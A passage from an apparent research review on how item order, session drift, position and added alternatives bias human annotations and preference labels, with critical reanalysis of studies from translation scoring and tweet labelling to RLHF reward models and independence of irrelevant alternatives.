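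Experiments on exam marking avoid the problem because the researcher decides which performances people see. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (Haar, 2004), a Heidelberg University dissertation, participants acted as a teacher and graded two students. The first student had done either well or badly, and an earlier task, presented as unrelated, had led participants to look for similarities or for differences. Those looking for similarities tended to move the second grade towards the first (assimilation), and those looking for differences tended to move it away (contrast). Assimilation was the stronger effect across three experiments. However, the earlier task was a form of priming between unrelated tasks, and effects of that general kind have often failed to replicate in large studies.

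In Haar's second set of experiments, participants questioned simulated students themselves and asked harder questions when they expected a good student, particularly early in the exam. An earlier performance can therefore affect the evidence a judge collects as well as the grade. Raters who talk to a chatbot before scoring it could also adjust their questions, for instance by asking easier ones after a weak first answer.

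### The same method applied to text labels

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, applied the lagged regression to text labelling. They reanalysed four datasets of labels from online raters, who received items in fixed batches. Several raters judged each batch, and all of them saw its items in the same order.

Two of the tasks each had two possible answers. In *textual entailment*, raters read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first. In event ordering, they read about two events and decided which had happened first. Ten raters judged each set of 20 entailment items or 10 event items. Experts' answers were the measure of quality, and the regression also adjusted for how often each rater gave one answer rather than the other.

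Among raters who agreed with the experts at least 60 per cent of the time, b, the coefficient for the previous answer, was −0.169 for entailment and −0.567 for event ordering. Both are in log-odds, as are score differences in the Bradley-Terry model. If a rater had a 50 per cent chance of saying "true" after saying "false", the chance after saying "true" would be 46 per cent for entailment and 36 per cent for event ordering. Neither coefficient was significant when the analysis included everyone, perhaps because some people had given the same answer to every item. Removing only those people gave −0.192 for entailment and −0.511 for event ordering.

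In the third task, raters scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Mathur and colleagues found no significant carry-over effect for any single emotion. Raters gave six other scores between one anger score and the next, which may have weakened any influence of the first on the second. There were also only 1,000 scores per emotion, which may have been too few to detect an effect.

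The fourth task is the closest of the four to scoring a chatbot's responses. Raters compared a machine translation from Spanish with a human reference translation and used a 100-point slider to rate how much of the meaning the machine translation had captured. At least 15 people judged each of the twelve sets of 100 items. The researchers used hidden checks, such as deliberately damaged translations, to classify raters as good, moderate or rejected. They rescaled each person's scores by that person's average and spread, and used the mean score from the good raters as the measure of quality.

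This time b was positive, so scores moved towards the previous score. The table gives b for the whole set and for each third of it.

| Raters | Whole set | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

If a good rater's scores typically vary by 25 points around their average, a previous score 25 points higher raises the next one by about three-quarters of a point. For a rejected rater, the increase is nearly five points. The rejected raters' scores also followed quality much less closely (c was 0.256, against 0.741 for good raters), so many of them may have left the slider near its last position. The decline among good and moderate raters suggests that people get used to the scale as they go.

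Mathur and colleagues then grouped translations by whether the previous one had received a low, middling or high score. With one rater per translation, those that followed a high score were rated 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low one. The gap was smaller but still present when scores were averaged over more raters, at 0.14 with five, 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with fifteen.

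Averaging the scores did not remove the gap because all fifteen raters had just read the same previous translation, which tended to move their scores in the same direction. If each rater had worked in a separate random order, the influence would have varied between raters and largely cancelled out.

On a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so b = 0.030 implies a gap of only about 0.07, compared with the observed 0.18. The shared order probably explains part of the difference. The mean score used to measure quality already contained the carry-over effect common to all the good raters, so controlling for it removed part of that effect. But the comparison of groups did not hold quality fixed, so slightly better translations may have followed the high-scoring ones by chance. The true effect is therefore probably larger than 0.030 suggests, but the gap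 of 0.18 may exaggerate it.

This does little harm to comparisons of translation systems, because the order was random and each system's output followed good and bad translations about equally often. But the scores of individual translations are still biased. Mathur and colleagues warn that this is a problem when those scores are used to train programs that score translations automatically, which are much like reward models.

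Mathur and colleagues cannot say why the effect was negative for the two-answer tasks and positive for the slider, because the tasks also differed in content and length. One plausible reason is that raters easily notice a run of identical answers and find it suspicious, whereas on a slider they start from their previous position. If so, pairwise choices would be more prone to alternation, and slider scores like PRISM's to assimilation.

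### Gradual changes over a session

To find session drift, researchers compare judgements made at different points in a series. Some drift is a sensible response to having seen only a few items. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) propose that a judge's score depends on how the current item ranks among those seen so far, and on how many there have been. A rater with no other knowledge who wants to report an item's percentile within the whole series should estimate the 75th percentile for the best of three items so far, but the 98th for the best of 49. Such a rater will avoid extreme scores early on, as Unkelbach and Memmert found judges do. The difference in score between an excellent response and a poor one would then be smaller at the start of a session than at the end, even if the rater was equally careful throughout.

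Other drift looks more like fatigue or inattention. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) examines the timestamps of labels that three students gave to 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, over about ten weeks. The students labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for unclear cases. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

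The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot, but the runs are close to the length expected by chance. Independent labels in the proportions of the final dataset would form runs of about 1.6 labels on average, and a batch with more neutral tweets would have longer runs. Agreement also did not fall when the students worked faster. It was stable between the first and second batches, when their speed increased most.

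Agreement depended far more on whether the students had labelled a tweet at about the same time. It was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines spread the later work over more days. People who label the same tweet in the same minute may also be sitting together or have the same recent tweets in mind, which could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Each batch contained different tweets, so a change in the material is hard to separate from a change in the students. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment that varied the order of tweets.

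Accuracy is easier to check with image labels, because the correct answer is usually clear. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) analysed records of 2,571 online raters who each sorted 200 small photographs into categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9 per cent. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for 18 raters (0.7 per cent), nine of whom had passed the project's attention checks.

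One of the 18 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate, while another had a brief lapse halfway through and recovered. Other raters remained accurate on the same images, so harder images were not the cause. But Mou and colleagues selected these people for their large declines, and among thousands of raters a few will decline that much by chance. Counting the raters who improved by more than 10 points would show how many declines to expect by chance. The records show that a rater can pass the usual checks and still become much less reliable partway through a session, but they give no reason to think this is common over 200 quick judgements.

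Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found little drift in judgements of taste in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the spread of the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unclear, in random order and without knowing which papers they came from. Eighty items from early in each person's sequence came up again later in disguise. One researcher gave 61 of them the same label as before, and the other 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and the changes did not lean clearly in either direction, so most of the inconsistency was not drift.

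Neither researcher became steadily more or less likely to label a use annoying within a batch. One labelled a larger share of the recent uses annoying in the second batch (10.0 per cent, up from 5.6), which the pair labelled on a different day, after analysing the first. The other reported that reading so many examples had made them notice certain uses more, although the share they labelled annoying stayed roughly level after the first fifth of the items. With so few annoying uses, the study could have missed a moderate trend. Both raters were experienced researchers working on their own project, and people who label text for an hourly wage may be less steady.

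## Annotation experiments on item order, session structure and earlier examples

Order and context effects are easier to isolate in annotation experiments than in court or sports records, because researchers decide what raters see, in what order and on which screen. Several teams have run such experiments with people labelling tweets, product reviews, images and online comments.

### Fifty tweets in a row

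Beck and colleagues looked for session drift in labels of 3,000 English tweets, which they divided at random into 60 batches of 50. Each of the 908 US-based raters judged one batch, deciding whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Fifteen people labelled each batch, which produced 44,550 usable judgements on each question.

Chance decided where each tweet fell in its batch, so the tweets in fiftieth place should be about as offensive as those in first place. If order made no difference, the share of tweets labelled offensive would stay level from start to finish. Instead it fell, and so did the share labelled hateful. The researchers fitted a straight line to each:

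share labelled = starting share + slope × position

The slope was −0.00057 per position for hate speech and −0.00090 for offensive language. Over the 49 steps from the first tweet to the fiftieth, the probability of a hateful label fell by 2.8 percentage points (49 × 0.057) and that of an offensive label by 4.4 points (49 × 0.090; the paper gives 4.5). Raters called about 30 per cent of all tweets hateful, so a drop of 2.8 points is roughly one-eleventh of that rate.

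At least three things could cause such a decline. Tired raters may read less carefully and miss insults. Contrast may make a rude tweet look mild after a vicious one. Raters may also learn as they go and stop flagging tweets that only looked bad at first. The cause matters because fatigue would make late labels worse, while learning would make them better.

The design cannot separate contrast, tiredness and learning, because all 15 raters of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so each tweet always followed the same one. To test for contrast, researchers would need to show the same tweet to some raters after a vicious tweet and to others after a harmless one. To tell tiredness from learning, they would need to show the same tweet early to some raters and late to others, and check which labels are more accurate. Beck and colleagues favour tiredness or boredom, partly because the number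 of judgements was the same in every version of the task, but they acknowledge that they could not test this.

The fixed order also makes the decline less certain than it looks. The published standard errors match the usual formula for 44,550 independent labels. But the 15 labels of each tweet are not independent, since a plainly hateful tweet gets 15 similar labels, all at the same position. If the correlation between two raters' labels of the same tweet were 0.3, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The slope for offensive language would then be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the slope for hate speech only 1.7, which chance could produce. Slightly milder tweets may have happened to land near the end of the batches. Beck and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the randomisation failed.

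### Five versions of the same task

The raters used five versions of the labelling screen. Version A put both questions about a tweet on one screen. B and C used two screens per tweet, with hate speech first in B and offensive language first in C. In D, raters answered the hate speech question for all 50 tweets, then went through them again for offensive language. E reversed the order of D. The table gives the estimated starting share for each version and the change by the fiftieth tweet, in percentage points. An asterisk marks slopes that Beck and colleagues report as significant.

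| Version | Hateful at start | Change by fiftieth tweet | Offensive at start | Change by fiftieth tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one screen | 27.7% | −1.9 | 54.7% | −5.9* |
| B: two screens, hate first | 30.4% | −1.5 | 61.6% | −5.3* |
| C: two screens, offensive first | 30.0% | −3.4* | 62.0% | −6.8* |
| D: all hate, then all offensive | 34.2% | −1.5 | 54.8% | −0.8 |
| E: all offensive, then all hate | 35.0% | −5.8* | 60.5% | −3.2 |

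Splitting the two questions across screens raised the starting share of offensive labels by about 7 points, more than the average decline over a whole batch. An earlier study by the same team found that splitting them changed the shares of both labels by five to seven points. This may be because raters who have just ticked "hate speech" see little point in also ticking "offensive" on the same screen, but have to answer separately when each question has its own screen.

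All ten slopes are negative, but the differences among them follow no obvious pattern. The decline in hate labels was significant only in the versions that asked about offensive language first, and offensive labels show no corresponding effect. Each estimate is very noisy, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Versions D and E allow one comparison despite the fixed order, because some raters answered a question about the tweets in their first pass and others answered the same question about the same tweets in their second. Averaged over the batch, the fitted lines imply that raters called 59 per cent of tweets offensive on a first pass and 54 per cent on a second. For hate speech the figures are 33 and 32 per cent. These declines are consistent with tiredness, but raters on a second pass had also already read every tweet and answered the other question about it, and either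 could have changed their answers. Tiredness also does not explain why the offensive labels in version D hardly declined during the second pass, when raters had done the most work.

### What raters see first

Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, studied context by controlling the opening of a session, in 17 experiments with 1,640 raters. Each rater read product or hotel reviews one at a time, scored how positive the reviewer was from 1 to 5, and could not go back. A review's reference score was its average among raters who had seen the reviews in random orders. The paper measured error as the average distance between a rater's scores and the reference scores.

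Some raters began with the three most positive of 20 food reviews and others with the two most negative. Raters who started with positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who started with negative reviews gave higher scores, which is a contrast effect. The results were almost identical on two recruitment platforms. However, the reviews that remain after the three most positive are more negative as a set, so lower scores are evidence of contrast only if they are lower than those same reviews normally receive.

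This effect is the opposite of the one in the translation-scoring data, where a high slider score slightly raised the next. Both results can be right. Raters may base their idea of an ordinary review on the first few they read and, once they have settled on a standard, still score each item a little too close to the previous one.

Raters who began with ordinary reviews in random order also became more accurate with practice. Their error was 19 per cent higher on the first five reviews than on the last five, and it had not levelled off after 15. Toker and colleagues therefore looked for opening reviews that would speed this up. They trained a program to predict from the first three reviews whether a rater would go on to make large or small errors, and it was right 61 per cent of the time. From it they derived rules for choosing three warm-up reviews. The first should not be extreme, the second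 should be very negative, and the third should be close to the middle of the scale. The second and third should also be reviews that raters broadly agree about.

With this opening, the error on 15 food reviews was 0.47 points, compared with 0.54 after three random warm-up reviews and 0.58 with no warm-up. More than a third of the improvement therefore came from having a warm-up of any kind. The same rules reduced the error on a second set of food reviews from 0.44 to 0.34, and on hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16.

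These figures leave out the error that even a perfect rater would make by giving whole numbers. If a review's reference score is 3.4, the best available answer is 3, which is 0.4 off. When this error is included, the improvement for the first set of food reviews falls from the reported 19 per cent to about 14. Toker and colleagues also added raters to each experiment's initial group as needed to reach statistical significance, which makes false positives more likely. The reference scores are averages of other people's opinions, so a smaller error means that a rater is closer to the consensus, which may not be right.

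In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people score 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One rater said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would. This too is a contrast effect, but the account is one person's guess about their own thinking.

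### When the first three suggestions are wrong

The start of a session could also teach raters how much to trust the source of what they are judging. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 raters. Each rater saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure attributed on screen to an AI, and the rater had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared all the figures by hand to control where the errors appeared.

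All raters saw the same three tables first, in random order. The three suggested figures were all correct for half the raters and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven tables were the same for everyone, with four wrong figures and three correct ones. The researchers expected the first three tables to affect how often raters later accepted wrong figures and rejected correct ones.

The two groups did not differ meaningfully in accuracy, in the share of wrong figures they accepted or in the share of correct figures they rejected. Excluding people who had given the same answer ten times did not change these results. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of two percentage points in accuracy between raters who had to type in a corrected figure and raters who did not. Any lasting effect of the first three suggestions on accuracy is therefore probably smaller than that.

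A brief effect could have gone undetected, because the software did not record the order in which each rater saw the last seven tables. Nobody can check whether the fourth judgement shifted before later ones returned to normal. Raters also received no feedback, and an error can only reduce trust if the rater spots it. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures but only 31 per cent of errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot, so some raters in the "all wrong" group may have thought the suggestions were fine.

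Raters' existing attitudes mattered more than the opening did. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it favourably accepted more wrong figures. Raters also rejected fewer figures when rejecting one meant finding and typing the right one. A preference project that requires a written explanation only when the rater chooses "both are bad" could likewise lose some of those answers because of the extra work.

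The task differs from Toker and colleagues', which may explain the different results. Raters can check an emissions figure against the table, whatever items came before. They have no such reference for deciding whether a review is a 3 or a 4, so they need another standard, and the reviews they have just read are the easiest one to use. If this is right, early items should influence judgements of tone or style in chatbot responses more than judgements of checkable facts.

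### How earlier items change what raters notice

Earlier items can also change which features a rater notices in later ones. In *How One Microtask Affects Another*, Newell and Ruths (2016) asked online workers to type five descriptive labels for each of ten images. In the first experiment, some workers began with five images of food and others with five images of dance, sport, music and similar activities. All of them then labelled the same five pictures of meals from different cultures.

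To measure how far apart the two groups' labels were, Newell and Ruths used the *total variation distance*, which is 0 when two groups give every answer equally often and 1 when they have no answers in common. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of the two groups giving answer x, it is

θ = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Calculating θ directly from samples of words exaggerates the difference, because many words occur only once or twice. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict from a worker's labels which images that worker had seen first. If the program is right with probability η, θ must be at least 2η − 1. A program that guesses at random is right half the time, which gives a lower bound of 0.

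The distance was at least 0.51, which means that the program guessed correctly about 76 per cent of the time. The program could combine small clues from all of a worker's labels, so this does not mean that half of the individual labels changed. In a second experiment, workers began with images of either food or kitchen objects and then labelled pictures containing both. The distance was at least 0.31. Newell and Ruths also rotated the order of the last five images, which showed how quickly the influence faded. It was 0.28 for the first image after the change and still 0.12 for the fifth.

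Workers who had started with five pictures of food used the word "food" much less, and in the first experiment they used fewer food words in total. The food words they did use were more varied and specific, such as "coffee", "cheese" and "apple". These workers seem to have decided that the presence of food was no longer worth mentioning and to have looked for what set each picture apart.

Newell and Ruths suggest that priming made specific food words come to mind more easily, while workers learned to ignore what all the pictures had in common. They did not test this explanation. Workers might also have avoided "food" because they were bored with typing it, or because they thought the requester wanted something more informative.

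*Chain Reactions* reports experiments in which people did short writing tasks in different orders. They found complex tasks less mentally demanding after other tasks on the same content, and started them faster after simpler tasks, but the quality of their work stayed the same. Annotators' speed or reported effort is therefore a poor substitute for checking the labels themselves.

### Several items on one screen

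Some projects show raters a small group of items at once. Zhuang and Young (2015), in *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, studied LinkedIn comments that raters labelled as acceptable or inappropriate. Raters saw up to five comments on the same post together. The context here comes from neighbouring items and need not involve carry-over from earlier ones.

One comment consisted of a short phrase and a link to a video. Under the same instructions, most raters accepted it when the four comments beside it also contained links, but most called it inappropriate when it was the only one with a link.

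To test such effects more systematically, Zhuang and Young used comments that trained employees had already judged, and varied what appeared beside them. Raters were less likely to catch an inappropriate comment when at least one other inappropriate comment was on the screen, and more likely to mark an acceptable comment as inappropriate when at least two others were inappropriate. Raters may expect bad comments to be rare and hesitate to mark several, and bad comments may make a good one beside them seem worse. However, raters wrongly marked acceptable comments as inappropriate less often when they saw them with other comments than when they saw them alone.

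Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*, built a model of how raters might produce this pattern. A rater either judges each comment on its own or ranks all five and marks the worst few, if any, as inappropriate. The ranking follows the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists. The model fitted the LinkedIn labels best when raters judged independently 79 per cent of the time and ranked the comments the other 21 per cent. When ranking, they marked no comments in over 60 per cent of cases and exactly one comment in about 25 per cent.

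These percentages come from the best-fitting model, and nobody observed raters switching between two methods. In Zhuang and Young's own model of similar data, raters instead tended to mark either all five comments or none. The changes in labels are firmer evidence than either model's account of how raters decided.

### Examples in the instructions

Raters usually see worked examples before they start labelling. Beck and colleagues leave to future research whether guidelines and tutorials anchor later labels. Their emissions experiment gave every rater the same two worked examples, one with a correct suggestion and one with a wrong one, so it cannot show how different examples would have affected the labels.

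The warm-up reviews used by Toker and colleagues are a reasonable substitute for worked examples, since they came before the real work and the choice of reviews changed the scores that followed. The important difference is that raters had to score the warm-up reviews without learning the right answer. Adding the answer could make an example a stronger anchor, but it could also make the anchor more accurate, which is the reason for including examples.

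Newell and Ruths provide evidence on instructions more generally. In one condition, workers saw a notice before the task naming a made-up funder interested in either food or objects. This changed the frequencies of some words, but too little for the program to tell the groups apart reliably. In another condition, the notice stated the purpose of the research, and workers had to pick that purpose from a list before continuing. The distance between the groups was at least 0.36, about as large as the effect of labelling five earlier images. Raters may therefore absorb little from guidelines they skim, and much more if they are quizzed on them.

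Examples in the guidelines also don't prevent later items from shifting raters' standards. The LinkedIn raters had definitions and several examples of both kinds of comment and had to pass a test before starting, but they still judged the same comment differently depending on the comments around it. A direct test of anchoring would randomly assign raters to one of two sets of examples that illustrate the same rules, one with long model answers and the other with short ones, and then compare how often each group prefers the longer response.

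### From labels to preferences

None of the raters in these experiments chose the better of two responses. A shift that lowers the ratings of both responses equally doesn't change which one a rater prefers, so the decline in offensive labels over 50 tweets (equivalent to about 0.18 points on the Bradley-Terry scale) would matter mainly when raters also label or score each response separately, for example by marking it as harmful.

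Tiredness could still affect pairwise choices in other ways. A rater who has stopped reading carefully may choose at random, which would make good and bad responses look more alike in the data. Or the rater may judge by something visible at a glance, such as length or formatting, so that labels from late in a session would favour those features. A falling share of "offensive" labels is not evidence for one effect over the other.

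The contrast effect that occurs when a session opens with extreme items should generalize best to projects that collect scores. It may be weaker there than in the review experiments, because a long response gives the rater more information than a short review does, and because capable models seldom produce three terrible responses in a row.

A change in what raters notice can favour one response over the other, so it is the most likely of these effects to alter a pairwise choice. The image experiments provide little evidence of how often this would happen. Workers could type any words they liked, so even a slight shift of attention affected what they wrote, but a pairwise choice changes only if the shift is large enough to reverse it.

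Researchers could adapt Newell and Ruths' design to find out. Half the raters would first judge five pairs that differ mainly in accuracy, and the other half would first judge five that differ mainly in tone. Everyone would then judge the same pairs, in which one response is friendlier and the other more accurate. If the two groups chose differently, the earlier comparisons would have changed what raters valued, and the size of the difference would show how much that change affected their preference labels.

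## Order and context within a single comparison of model responses

The order of the responses, the presence of a third or fourth response, and whether the rater has to choose between responses or score them can all influence a judgement. This is true even of a rater's first comparison of the day, which has no earlier items to influence it. Researchers have measured some of these effects on judgements of chatbot responses, so this evidence relies less on analogy with other tasks.

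### Two ways to measure a position effect

The more informative method is to show the same pair in both orders. Suppose response A's true score is d points higher than B's, and whichever response comes first gains p points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, A's advantage is d + p when it comes first and d − p when it comes second. If raters choose A 80 per cent of the time when it is first and 70 per cent when it is second, those advantages are 1.39 and 0.85 points. Then d is half their sum, 1.12 points, and p is half their difference, 0.27 points.

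The cheaper method is to count how often raters choose the first response across a dataset. This works only if the order of responses was random. Otherwise, better responses may have appeared more often in one position, which would look the same in the count as a position effect. In *PerSo* (2026), a test in which people and language models choose between two persuaders, the correct answer happened to be second in most of the items that people saw, so people who answered well would have chosen the second option more often even without a position effect.

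The randomisation must also happen before people judge. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined three sets of human preferences and found that people had chosen "Response B" almost exactly half the time. But the researchers had assigned the labels A and B at random after people made their choices, so the split would have been even however strongly the original screen positions had influenced those choices.

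### Human position effects

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the counting method on a dataset in which three to five raters usually judged each pair. The raters' combined verdict favoured Response 2 in 41.6 per cent of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5 per cent, and the rest averaged out to no preference. With about 9,100 pairs, chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 5.1 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.13 points on the Bradley-Terry scale.

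Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters were more impressed by what they had read last. Raters also scored each response for helpfulness, and Response 2 had the higher score in 39.3 per cent of pairs, against 33.9 per cent for Response 1. These scores don't establish that the second responses were better, because raters had both responses in front of them while scoring, and position could have influenced the scores too.

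Raters favoured the second response most when their preference was mild. They found Response 2 slightly better in 18.5 per cent of pairs and Response 1 slightly better in 14.8 per cent, a ratio of 1.25. For stronger preferences, the ratio is about 1.06. If the second responses were better by a constant amount, strong preferences should favour them at least as much as mild ones do. The pattern fits raters choosing the second response because of its position when the two seem nearly equal, although an uneven mix of models could also produce it.

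In a study by Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), *PARIKSHA*, workers in India compared responses in ten Indian languages, with three people judging each pair. The researchers repeated 10 per cent of the pairs, nearly 2,000, with the responses in reverse order. On average, more than 90 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same, and the researchers concluded that position bias was very low.

Some features of the design made the verdict less likely to change when the order was swapped. Raters could call a tie, and two equally bad responses are a tie in either order. The study also compared every model with every other, so one response was probably much better in many pairs. Each verdict was the majority vote of three raters, which can make an order effect look smaller than it is for individual raters. If each rater chooses A 90 per cent of the time when it is first and 80 per cent when it is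 second, the majority chooses it 97 and 90 per cent of the time.

The two results are compatible. An effect as large as the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference would change a rater's chance of choosing A by about 7 percentage points if the responses were equally good, and by about 2 points if A otherwise won 90 per cent of the time. An effect that small could easily have contributed, along with ordinary inconsistency, to the roughly 10 per cent of verdicts that changed in PARIKSHA.

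Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 75 online workers each judge 15 pairs of answers to one question. The workers saw every pair in both orders and could not choose a tie. On average, they chose the same position both times in 20 per cent of pairs, counting only the position, first or last, for which this was more common. Random guessing would give about 25 per cent for each position.

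Being below the guessing rate does not rule out a position effect. A rater with firm preferences and no position effect would never choose the same position twice, while an indecisive one might choose each position twice equally often. The evidence for a position effect is the difference between the two. If F is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the first response both times, and L the share in which the rater chose the last one both times, then

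share of all choices that went to the first response = 0.5 + (F − L)/2

If both shares were 20 per cent, the raters were inconsistent but not biased towards either position. If one was 20 per cent and the other zero, they chose the favoured position 60 per cent of the time. The published figure is consistent with both cases. Raters also saw both versions of a pair in the same set of 30 comparisons, so some may have recognised the pair and repeated their earlier verdict, which would hide a position effect.

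The best evidence that position influences people comes from *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original participants back after two years to talk to four models at once, each in its own panel on the same screen. The software randomised which model appeared in which panel, so quality should have been equal across positions on average. When people ranked the models, they showed a mild bias towards those further to the right.

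This matches the direction of the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference if people read from left to right. But participants ranked whole conversations that they had helped to shape, and they could choose which model to talk to first and how much to say to each. Position may have influenced both those choices and the final ranking. Together, the four studies suggest that the position of a model's response usually has a small effect on human preferences, though the effect may be larger in close comparisons.

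### Adding a third response

Luce's axiom is also known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If S and T are two sets of responses that both contain A and B, the odds between A and B must be the same in both:

P(A chosen from S) / P(B chosen from S) = P(A chosen from T) / P(B chosen from T)

People violate this rule in at least two well-known ways. One is the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes more choices from the options it resembles than from the others. For example, a second Italian restaurant on a street is likely to take more customers from the first one than from the Indian restaurant next door.

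In the *decoy effect*, a new option makes a similar but better option more attractive. Suppose a rater is choosing between a concise answer and a detailed one, and is also shown a third answer that is as detailed as the second but contains a mistake. The third answer is clearly worse than the detailed one, but not clearly worse than the concise one, which has less detail. The detailed answer now clearly beats one of the alternatives, and raters may choose it more often even if nobody chooses the third. Such an increase would violate Luce's axiom, under which an added option can reduce the other options' shares but never increase them.

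Huber, Payne and Puto reported the decoy effect in 1982 in choices between consumer products. Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued in 2014 that it occurs mainly when numbers describe every feature of the options, and found that it usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. A written response has no number for clarity or tone, so reading one is more like tasting the drink. Decoy effects on preference labels are possible, but they may therefore be smaller than in the classic experiments.

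The similarity effect is more likely to matter because model responses to the same prompt are often near-duplicates. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences over text cannot satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any text has others that mean practically the same. In its example, the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half cats. Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog". But a model that scores all three equally predicts that the share choosing "dog" will fall from a half to a third.

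### A worked example with near-duplicates

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer explanations of the tides that use a simple analogy, and the other 40 prefer a full scientific account. Responses A1 and A2 use the same analogy in slightly different words, and response B is the scientific account. Raters who prefer the analogy choose between A1 and A2 at random when both are available.

| | A1 and B shown | A1, A2 and B shown |
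|---|---|---|
| Raters choosing A1 | 60 | 30 |
| Raters choosing A2 | not shown | 30 |
| Raters choosing B | 40 | 40 |
| Fitted score of A1 minus fitted score of B | +0.41 | −0.29 |

Nobody in this example changes their mind about analogies, but a reward model based on the axiom scores A1 above B in the first case and below B in the second. The model's formula counts B's 40 votes against A1's 30 as evidence that B is better, when the analogy's supporters have only split their votes. Unlike the decoy effect, which would change the judgements themselves, this error comes entirely from the formula used to interpret them.

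Xu and colleagues work out when such an error reverses the result. They assume two groups of raters, each of which likes one style and is indifferent between responses in that style. Let z be the share of the language model's responses that are in the majority's preferred style, and let n be the number of responses on each screen. With enough data, the minority's style receives the higher score whenever there are at least three responses per screen and the majority's share of raters is below

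(z − zⁿ) / (1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ)

This is the average proportion of responses in the majority's style on screens that show both styles. If the two styles had equal scores, the reward model would predict that the majority's style wins that proportion of the time. If the majority's style wins less often than that, its score falls below the other style's.

For pairs, the formula always gives a threshold of 0.5, so the style that most raters prefer wins. If 80 per cent of the language model's responses are in that style, the threshold is 0.60 with three responses per screen and 0.66 with four. A style that 60 per cent of raters prefer would therefore win with pairs and lose with groups of four. The more often the language model writes in the popular style, the more the votes for that style are split among several responses.

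Xu and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, with instructions to prefer concise answers 30 per cent of the time and informative ones 70 per cent. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70 per cent of the time, however many responses there were. A reward model trained on pairs correctly predicted about 70 per cent of choices in new pairs. A second reward model, trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, did worse than chance because it gave the GPT-3.5 responses higher scores.

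The three GPT-4 responses shared about 70 per cent of the votes, or 23 per cent each, while the single GPT-3.5 response received 30 per cent. The experiment shows that a practical reward model can make this error, but not how often human raters would cause it, because it used one prompt, simulated raters and an extreme mix of responses. Real raters may also prefer some responses to others in the same style, which would make the vote split less even.

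### What follows for ranking several responses

The error arises when raters choose only their favourite from a larger set. If they rank every response, developers can avoid it by splitting each ranking into pairs. In the tides example, 60 raters place A1 above B and 40 place it below, just as they would if they saw only those two. Ouyang and colleagues used this approach to train InstructGPT, with rankings of four to nine responses. Fitting a Plackett-Luce model to the complete rankings is less accurate here. It puts the analogy first, but estimates the odds in its favour as 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 2.

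Splitting a ranking into pairs doesn't remove the influence of the other responses on the rater. If a flawed third answer made the detailed answer look better, that advantage remains in the pair that compares the detailed answer with the concise one. To test this directly, researchers could show some raters only A and B, show others A and B with a third response, and compare the share of each group that ranks A above B.

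Vote splitting could have affected the opening choices in PRISM-X, where participants picked their favourite of four responses. Two of the models had the same starting point and were trained further on the same PRISM preferences. If their responses were similar, they would have split the votes of people who liked that style, and both would have looked less popular compared with the other two models. After the conversations, Kirk and colleagues also collected full rankings and separate scores, which do not have this problem.

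### Joint and separate evaluation

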